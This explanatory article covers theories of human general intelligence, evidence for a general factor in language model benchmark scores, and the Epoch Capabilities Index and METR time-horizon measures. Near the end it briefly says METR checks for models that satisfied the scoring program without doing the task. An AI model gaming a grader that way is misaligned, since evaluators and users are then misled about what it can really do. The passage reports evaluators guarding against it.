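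Other evidence might count against the idea that tests correlate because they share elements. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three objections from Jensen and Hans Eysenck. First, some very narrow tests load highly on g, although they should use few elements. Second, repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, while some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly. Third, if the elements are spread randomly across tests, brain damage should impair everything a little, but it sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest. This third objection is also a problem for Jensen and Eysenck, because it counts against a single general ability too.

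Van der Maas and colleagues proposed **mutualism** instead. They compare the mind to a lake. Good lakes might have cleaner water, more fish and more plants than bad ones, but not because of some "lake factor". The parts of the ecosystem help one another to thrive. Similarly, a better memory might help a child learn better strategies, which then make memory more efficient. Their equation for the growth of a mental process x is:

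dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The first term describes growth at a rate set by aᵢ that levels off at a limit Kᵢ. The second adds the boost from every other process j, with strength Mᵢⱼ. When growth stops, each process has reached xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, which is its own limit plus the boosts from the other processes.

If two processes help each other with a strength of 0.5, a child whose limits are both 10 ends up at 20 on both. A child with a limit of 13 for the first process and 10 for the second ends up at 24 and 22, so the higher limit for one process raises both levels. If the limits vary independently and by the same amount across children, the final levels correlate at 0.8. Three processes need a strength of only about 0.32 to produce the same correlation, and therefore the same matrix.

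If mutualism is correct, progress in one ability should lead to later progress in another, which researchers can check by following children over time. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and reported this effect for associative learning and abstract reasoning. A comment on their study, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026), disputes that the data establish this effect.

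**Process overlap theory**, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, is a modern version of sampling theory. According to the theory, most tests require the same few executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and suppressing a tempting wrong answer, along with verbal or spatial processes that fewer tests need. The main difference from Thomson's theory is that strengths in one domain can't make up for weaknesses in another, because the chance of solving a problem is the product of the chances of meeting each kind of demand.

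For example, take two people who have a 50% and a 90% chance of meeting a problem's verbal demands. If both have a 90% chance of meeting its executive demands, they solve it 45% and 81% of the time. If that chance is 30%, they solve it 15% and 27% of the time, so the verbal difference matters much less. The theory therefore predicts that tests correlate more strongly in groups with weaker executive processes.

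The evidence for this is mixed. Deary and colleagues tested a related prediction in a commentary on Kovacs and Conway's article, using data on 681 people with an average age of about 73. The general factor explained 53% of the variance for those whose frontal lobes had shrunk the most and 29% for those whose had shrunk the least, but the difference was not statistically significant. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, reanalysed results from tasks designed to measure executive processes. General factors reflecting processing speed in those tasks correlated only moderately with the general factor from reasoning tests.

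Defenders of a causal g reply that their critics have misunderstood them. Linda Gottfredson, in another commentary on the same article, says she knows of no g theorist who believes that g corresponds to a single process or place in the brain. In her view, g emerges from many interacting processes but then acts as one thing. Similarly, an engine's power depends on many parts but still determines how fast the car can climb any hill. Deary and colleagues also suggest that many separate biological differences could add up to a more or less efficient brain, which then affects performance on every test. They report that measures of brain structure explain up to 20% of the variance in g, at least in older people. This gives some support to a biological basis but leaves most of the variance unexplained.

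Gottfredson also argues that g predicts success at school and work, and that broad abilities add little or nothing to the prediction. This is a good reason to measure g, but not to think of it as a cause. An index of general health may predict lifespan better than any single measurement, even if it only summarises the state of the heart, lungs and kidneys.

Genetic data can test the idea more directly. If a single g were responsible, genes linked to some outside trait should relate to the various mental tests in proportion to how strongly those tests depend on g. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (2025) checked this for 20 traits, using a genetic g based on seven cognitive measures. Five of the traits, including educational attainment and ADHD, departed substantially from the pattern. The other 15 fitted reasonably well,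 as a causal g predicts, although other theories might also explain it.

*Beyond Simple Averaging* (2026) describes a broad consensus that some kind of general ability exists. Whether g is a cause or an index makes no difference when predicting how well someone will do at work, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to raise g. Raising a common cause would improve performance on every test that depends on it, but an index can go up when only one of its components does.

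## Whether language models have a general factor

On most sets of benchmarks, language models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and the tendency is usually stronger than in people. Researchers have found it in both obsolete models and the latest AI agents. They disagree about how many smaller dimensions accompany the general factor, G. As with g in people, it is unclear whether G reflects one underlying ability or just summarises many abilities that happen to improve together.

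### Early studies, 2023 and 2024

The early studies are out of date because they cover models far weaker than today's, but they had most of the same problems as newer work.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from the HELM benchmark collection. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, a little higher than in people. Yet the researchers settled on three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (the ability to predict the next fragment of text). Together they explained about 82% of the variance. The factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so there could still be a general factor above them, as in the human hierarchy.

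The choice of tasks helps to explain why language modelling formed a separate factor. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and answer questions, correlated positively with reasoning scores (0.44) but negatively with language modelling scores (−0.50). Studies that leave out tests of raw prediction can't detect this trade-off. The sample was very small for factor analysis, and the three factors fitted the data poorly, although a second statistical method produced much the same three.

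Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Ilić analyzed the scores of 1,232 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. A single factor explained 85% of the variance, both in this group and in a separate group of 88 models on ten language tests. Parallel analysis suggested a second factor in the larger group, but it correlated at 0.8 with the first and had no clear meaning, so Ilić dropped it.

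The 85% is partly due to the choice of tests and models. Of the 22 tests in the larger group, 19 were sections of MMLU, a single multiple-choice exam. The leaderboard also contains many slightly altered copies of the same models. In the extreme case, a table with 50 copies of a strong model and 50 copies of a weak one would have correlations close to 1 between all its tests, because it contains only two distinct models.

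Ilić and Gignac dealt with the copies by removing models whose scores or names were too similar, which cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591. They had expected to find four broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory with a general factor above them, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A general factor alone didn't fit well either, but a general factor plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading did. The general factor explained 66% of the variance across 12 tests, and the average correlation between tests was 0.73. Larger samples with more near-copies gave very similar results, so copies are probably not the main reason for the strong factor.

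Measurement error weakens correlations, which explains part of the difference from people. The models' tests had a median reliability of 0.97, since many of them contain hundreds of questions and models don't get tired. Ilić and Gignac think 0.75 to 0.80 is realistic for the parts of an IQ test. If two tests are equally reliable, dividing their correlation by the reliability corrects for the error. This correction would raise the human average from about 0.47 to about 0.6 and the models' average only from 0.73 to 0.75, closing a little under half of the gap. The narrow choice of tests may explain some of the rest. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and the verbal parts of a standard IQ test correlate at 0.55 to 0.60 even in people.

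Ilić and Gignac called their factor artificial general ability rather than intelligence, and they think "achievement" might describe it better. Their argument resembles Chollet's. A language model has trained on an enormous amount of text that may contain problems very similar to those in the tests, so a high score could reflect acquired expertise, much as a student can pass an exam by studying past papers. They leave the question open, and factor analysis can't settle it because measures of achievement also correlate with one another, as did the school marks in Spearman's original evidence for g.

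### The rise and fall of G

In April 2026, Krakauer asked whether G changes as models change. The data cover 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, from GPT-2 to Gemini 3 Pro, and 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores are missing because developers replace benchmarks quickly. Only 19 models have scores on all five main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

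| Models included | Number of models | Benchmarks | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, with the time trend removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

To remove the time trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance from the line. A model that scored 70% when the line predicted 60% would get +10. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. Models that scored above the line on one benchmark still tended to score above it on the others. The leftover scores had an average correlation of 0.71, and all ten correlations were positive.

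The "fall" in the paper's title is mainly the drop from 92% to 77% between the two periods with seven models each. Krakauer attributes it to specialisation. Until early 2024, most developers took the same approach, training bigger networks on more text. After that they began to diverge, for example by tuning models for programming. Krakauer argues that the time trend can't be responsible, since the models within a period date from nearly the same time.

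This is plausible but weakly supported, mainly because it is based on only seven models. A correlation of 0.71 among seven models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.95. An average of ten correlations is less noisy, but the two periods could still differ this much by chance.

The periods also differ in ways unrelated to specialisation. The earlier one lasted 13 months and the later one six, so general progress had more time in the earlier period to raise all the scores together and inflate the correlations, as in the example of the two pooled generations. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, so saturation of the easier benchmarks may have weakened the later correlations even if the underlying abilities were as closely linked as before.

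The 64% figure for the last period is weaker still, because it rests on four models. Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for them and suggests that a second factor may be appearing, separating models that reason at length from those that rely on recall. But the method used inflates every eigenvalue by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models. With four models the inflation is a third, so the second eigenvalue is 1.41 on the usual scale. Four models can produce only three components, so on four benchmarks the eigenvalues of those components average 1.33 even for random scores. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible with so few models. In the seven datasets where it was possible, no second factor passed the test.

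Krakauer attaches the most importance to a change in what G measures. Adding DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, to the data on five benchmarks turns the first eigenvector by 6.4 degrees, while most other steps turn it by 1 to 3 degrees. Krakauer sees this as a shift in what general intelligence means for AI. However, removing that model from the full sample turns the eigenvector by 5.6 degrees, so one unusual model could account for the shift. The shift is also small, because two sets of weights that differ by 6.4 degrees will rank models almost identically.

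#### Reasoning and execution

After subtracting G from the scores, Krakauer found two pairs of benchmarks that still correlated positively. MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.59) form a "reasoning" cluster, and GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53) form an "execution" cluster. Correlations between the clusters were mostly negative, reaching −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Krakauer concludes that G hides trade-offs between capabilities.

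Much of this is a by-product of the arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in G, so subtracting G is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. The remainders must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on others. When n equally noisy tests share nothing except G, the remaining correlations average −1/(n − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests. Krakauer's average is −0.24, so it is no evidence of a trade-off.

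The clusters themselves are harder to dismiss, because this arithmetic doesn't explain why particular pairs stay strongly positive. But they may reflect difficulty rather than two kinds of thinking. GSM8K and HumanEval are the easier benchmarks, and the best models all scored near the top on both while their scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond were still spread out. The clusters also weren't entirely stable. From the first period of seven models to the second, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond after subtracting G fell from 0.92 to 0.13, while the correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond barely changed (−0.74 and −0.77).

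### Agents and other recent models

In Krakauer's five benchmarks, the model gives a single answer to each question. Many newer benchmarks test agents, models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. If working as an agent and answering questions were separate abilities, we would expect a set of tests covering both to produce a second large factor.

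Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for a general factor in scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The sample is 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with complete scores on 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are proxies for paid work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and two versions of τ-Bench (tool use over many steps). The other eight mostly test academic knowledge, scientific programming and the handling of long texts.

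The work benchmarks did not form a separate factor. They correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variance. Parallel analysis kept only one factor because the second eigenvalue was 0.91, well below the 1.57 that chance could produce.

Zhu also measured how much G helps to predict scores left out of the calculation. For each of the four work benchmarks, Zhu predicted the scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small but larger than chance would explain, at least with the prediction methods that worked best. With another family of methods, which predicted less well, the simple average did better. So a single number captures most of the differences between these models, but it leaves out some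 real structure that is too weak to count as a factor.

Another 2026 study, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, supports the same conclusion. It tested how many dimensions are needed to predict missing scores across 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and two worked best. The larger dimension is general capability, and the smaller one is a tendency to do better in some subject areas than others.

An agent's harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results, can also add a dimension. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares models on 54 benchmarks for agents. When eight models used the same harness, the first component explained 74% of the variance. With 16 combinations of models and harnesses, the first component explained 67%, and a second component, which reflected the harness, explained 10%. Rankings of agents that use different harnesses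 therefore partly measure the harnesses.

G looks weaker when the tests come from psychology. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models tasks based on experiments with people, and the first component explained only 39% of the variance. Parallel analysis kept two dimensions, or just one when limited to 12 key measures. Tests of working memory had a correlation of only 0.08 in models, compared with 0.32 in people. The models' scores were highly reliable, so measurement error can't explain the low correlation. Developers have much less reason to train models on these psychology tasks than on well-known benchmarks, so some of G's usual strength may come from researchers' choice of benchmarks.

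Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. They also gave models three tests that psychologists use to examine patients. Scores on these tests correlated with general capability but also reflected something else. In one test, the model has to find hidden tokens without reopening boxes that it should know are empty. On a hard version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 with an added text description, which gave no extra information about where the tokens were. People's results did not differ significantly between pictures and text. A general factor based on text benchmarks would miss this kind of weakness.

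### "Claudiness" and the second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks more closely at what remains in benchmark scores after accounting for general capability. Epoch used the data behind its capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks, but kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variance, roughly the same share as in people. All its weights were positive and fairly similar. Epoch filled in many missing scores using the five most similar models, which may make the pattern look tidier than it is.

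The second component was only borderline statistically significant. Models score high on it if they are better at operating computers and completing office tasks than their general capability would suggest, and worse at understanding video and solving the hardest mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o. An Epoch employee had already recognised the pattern from the component's benchmark weights and said "it's Claude", which gave the component its name.

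Epoch's explanation is that Anthropic has concentrated on programming and other work for agents, and that its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics too because it made no similar effort there. If training on one kind of task improved all others equally, a company's priorities wouldn't show up in its models' profiles. The component is therefore evidence that training on one kind of task improves other kinds less, though the evidence is weak, as Epoch says. It also concerns only the differences that remain after accounting for general capability, so training on programming could still improve mathematics a lot, just less than it improves programming.

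Epoch uses the component to compare two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each must be improved separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, because customers want models that can do everything and developers therefore work on all the abilities at once.

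### What could produce G

The two worlds are extremes, and several other explanations lie between them. A correlation across models comes from differences between the models, so something that is identical for every model can't cause it. Having two hands, for example, doesn't explain why some people type faster than others. Nearly all language models have a similar design and train on text from the internet, but these similarities alone don't explain why the models that are better at law are also better at chemistry.

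**Shared training data** can contribute to G only if some models get more or better data than others. A large collection of text covers law, chemistry and programming, so a model trained on a better collection would do better at all three. Removing the time trend wouldn't rule out this explanation, because two developers can have very different data on the same date.

Detrending does rule out the possibility that G is only a trend over time, with later models better at everything. Krakauer's first component still explained 77% of the variance after detrending. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variance in the first factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the variance common to the tests from 75% to 60%. The size of this drop is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33), but a dominant factor remained.

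Detrending can also remove too little or too much. Krakauer's straight lines can't follow progress that speeds up or levels off, so part of the trend may remain in the data. And if a real general ability has been growing over time, detrending removes that growth along with everything else that changed.

Subtracting the time trend from test scores removes none of the effect of model size. Suppose a company releases a large and a small model on the same day each year, and the large one always scores 10 points higher on every test. After the trend is subtracted, every large model is 5 points above the trend line on every test and every small one is 5 points below it, so the leftover scores correlate perfectly across tests.

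Model size explains some of the positive manifold, but far from all of it. Size correlated with the general factor at 0.48 in Ilić's data and 0.54 in Ilić and Gignac's, so it explained roughly a quarter of the factor's variance. Most of the gain in Ilić and Gignac's sample came from the step up to about 10 billion weights. In *CogBattery*, the correlation between the first component and the logarithm of size was 0.80. Kearns removed the effect of size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). According to Zhu, this lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, close to the human figure.

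*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined answers to individual questions by more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. A general factor plus a smaller factor for each of six benchmarks described the answers best. Larger models reliably scored higher on the general factor, but scores on most of the smaller factors hardly depended on size. Scores on the factor for following instructions, for example, depended on how developers had tuned the model.

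A bigger network might have more of one general ability, or it might just have room for more separate skills. Size would raise every score in either case, so explaining the scores by size doesn't rule out a shared ability.

**Shared methods of testing** can also make scores correlate. A model that handles multiple-choice questions badly will lose points in every subject that uses them, and a poor harness can lower a model's scores on every task. Detrending doesn't remove these effects, because models released at the same time can differ in how well they handle a format. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* used the same harness for every model and still found a strong first component, so differences between harnesses can't be its main cause.

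Other effects of testing are harder to identify. Hardy and colleagues found links between questions that neither the general factor nor the benchmark factors could explain. Some of their more flexible statistical models fitted the data well even when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so the benchmarks' names are a poor guide to which questions belong together. These effects matter most at the top of the ranking. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the language models by the general factor, about 90% of those in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 10%, but only one stayed in the top 1%.

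In Epoch's contingent world, benchmark scores correlate because **developers improve every benchmark at once**. Detrending removes the improvement they all share, such as the whole industry getting better at mathematics and programming in the same year, but not the differences between developers. A rich company can pay for training data in 20 fields while a poor one can afford little in any. The rich company's models will then be better in all 20, even if progress in one field never helps another. Krakauer's detrended 77% is therefore compatible with a contingent world.

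**A shared ability** is also compatible with all these figures. The best evidence for it comes from how language models developed. Epoch points out that early models, trained only to predict text from the web, overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. Their developers hadn't worked on each task separately, so at least some of the improvement across these skills must have come from that one kind of training.

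There is also evidence of separate abilities. In Burnell and colleagues' data, instruction-tuned models reasoned better but predicted text less well. Hardy and colleagues found that tuning associated with better instruction following was also associated with lower scores on a story-based reasoning benchmark, after accounting for the general factor. Epoch adds that developers now invest heavily in training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if general training were enough. None of this is decisive, because data bought for one industry might improve other skills too.

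A better test would be to train a model on one kind of task and measure how much it improves at other tasks that its developers never worked on. Epoch suggests an easier version, which is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into the training data, and check whether it correlates with general capability. *CogBattery* and the tests of Haznitrama and colleagues come close to Epoch's version. Both found a connection with general capability or model size, but general capability also left a good deal unexplained, which suggests that the truth is somewhere between the two worlds. Outsiders don't know exactly what the models trained on, though, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

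The answer affects how a sudden jump in capability could happen. In a deep world, one discovery that raised the shared ability would raise scores on every test that depends on it, including tests nobody had prepared for. In a contingent world, a broad jump would require many separate advances at the same time. Epoch expects broad progress to continue in that world too, but only while developers can keep paying for every improvement on every benchmark.

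## How models are placed on a single capability scale

A general factor is easiest to calculate when every model has taken every test, but few models have. Two other measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon, work better when scores are missing. The ECI combines whatever benchmark results exist into one number per model. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

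### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It closely resembles item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who took different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

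Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1 (both numbers are invented). A model with a capability of 150 should score 27%, one at 160 should score 50%, and one at 174 should score 80%. Scores rise more slowly as they approach 100%, so going from 190 to 200 raises the expected score only from 95% to 98%.

A benchmark's slope determines the range of capability over which it can distinguish models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, the benchmark of Chollet's puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty more sharply, but is of little use outside a narrow range.

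The index can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests. In this invented example, both slopes are 0.1.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | not tested |
| Model Y | 88% | 27% |
| Model Z | not tested | 50% |

We can set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 130. Model X scores 50% on it, so X's capability is also 130. Model Y scores 88% on it, which puts Y 20 points higher, at 150. Y scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 10 points above Y, at 160. Model Z scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so Z's capability is also 160, 30 points above X.

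The positions of the hard benchmark and Z depend on Y's position. Suppose Y's developer had trained it on questions much like those in the easy benchmark, and this had raised its score there to 95%. Y would move up to 159, and the hard benchmark and Z would both move up to 169, even though Z's result was the same.

Real data contain many more links, so one misleading score distorts the results less. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with fewer than four scores. They then used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

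The data can't determine the scale's zero or its unit, so researchers have to choose them. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, because the gaps between capability and difficulty stay the same. Doubling them all and halving every slope doesn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. For the public index, Epoch instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 isn't 50% more capable than one at 100, just as 15°C isn't 50% hotter than 10°C.

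Epoch AI describes its capability scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The formula makes this true in one sense, because a ten-point gain on the scale always multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 by about 2.7, much as 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten.

But this regularity comes from the choice of curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, so that ten points add the same number of percentage points anywhere between those limits. It explained 86.8% of the variance in scores, against 86.4% for the S-curve, so the data hardly favour either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar objection and compares ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain as going from 85 to 100. The order of the models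 is therefore more trustworthy than the relative size of the gaps between them, and a claim about a jump depends on those gaps.

The formula predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained 71% of the variance on average, and on those with more than 40 scores it explained 81%. Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench.

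#### Uncertainty and Anthropic's version

Ho and colleagues found the single best-fitting set of values for capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each. The published ECI is the average of the plausible values for a model's capability, with a 90% credible interval. If the statistical model is right, the true value has a 90% chance of lying inside that interval. Epoch also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and assumes the noise shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%.

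In July 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI scores them at 161.6 and 161.1, with intervals of roughly 159 to 165 and 159 to 164, so their order is uncertain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because they define the scale, not because Epoch knows their abilities perfectly. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to these two. Because Epoch fits all the scores together, new results for some models can slightly change the scores of others.

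Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the company's safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, the AECI follows Epoch's approach but combines internal benchmarks with external ones. Internal tests can be harder than public ones and are less likely to leak into training data, which should help with the strongest models, but outsiders can't recalculate the score. The two indices also aren't interchangeable, because a model's score depends on which benchmarks are included.

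### Time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), mostly at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They used 170 tasks, of which 66 were single steps of software work that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Most of the rest were software tasks lasting between a minute and 30 hours. Seven were machine learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours each.

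To find out how long the tasks take people, the researchers recruited professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers used their own estimates of the length instead.

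Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Leaving out the failures may make hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed the most time are probably the most likely to give up. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert at work, because the expert would already know the project.

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, using tools such as a command line. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, the pass mark is roughly what a successful person achieves. The last step is to fit a curve for each model:

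chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%), and β is the steepness of the curve. The formula has the same shape as the one for ECI, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. But the difficulties come from human times instead of the models' scores, so the scale has a natural unit, the minute. Each model also has its own steepness, whereas in ECI each benchmark has its own.

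The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon, for example, is h divided by 4^(1/β). A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 would have an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes.

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 34 seconds | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result a lot.

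#### What a two-hour horizon means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings. A two-hour horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long it works on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because separate people could solve them in parallel. In a typical long task, such as debugging a complex system, each step depends on earlier ones.

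A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average over tasks that a model finds easy and tasks that it finds hard. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, when the model's 50% horizon was estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, which flattens the curve relating success rate to task length. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons therefore reflects differences between tasks as well as unreliability on any one task.

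Kwa and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew tasks and attempts at random from the real ones, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and fitted the curve again. They did this 10,000 times and used the spread of the results to get the confidence interval. Much of the error is common to all the models, because an easy selection of tasks raises every model's horizon. The growth in horizons over time is therefore more certain than the horizon of any one model.

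#### Changes to the tasks

In January 2026, METR revised its tasks because few were left that the best models couldn't do. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the new set. METR corrected or updated 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks that take humans at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

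The revision narrowed the uncertainty for strong models and also moved the estimates, although the models hadn't changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes most of the movement to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and only a small part to the new software for running the tests. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but the revision made progress look faster because older models tended to move down and newer ones up.

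In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected the published figures. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are few failures to fit the curve to, so the model's horizon depends on a handful of very long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

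### What the two measures leave out

The choice of tests affects both measures. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, but it can use only existing ones with enough results. Ho and colleagues say their selection probably leans towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. Their method also treats each benchmark as a single score, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. A model that excels in one narrow field can get a low ECI.

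METR draws its tasks mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields it has found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A two-hour horizon on METR's tasks therefore doesn't show that a model can do every two-hour intellectual task.

Developers can tune models to known tests, which raises scores more than it raises general capability. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results with benchmarks on which they hadn't. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress at the time. The difference wasn't statistically significant, because random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size. With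 only 19 benchmarks, though, the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

It also couldn't detect training that raised scores on both groups. Epoch accepts that tuning may inflate some ECI scores, and says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do more of this tuning. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards to limit the effect of companies reporting only their best results.

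**Automatic scoring** favours tasks with a clear right answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that ECI and the time horizon both concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers can train models on the same checks, so models may improve faster in these areas than in others.

A model can also pass a test with poor work. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR searches its results for models that satisfied the scoring program without doing the task, and people review the suspicious cases.

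Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length. Their performance improved at a similar rate on both, which is some evidence that progress isn't confined to tidy work. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so they can't represent jobs where success is hard to define.

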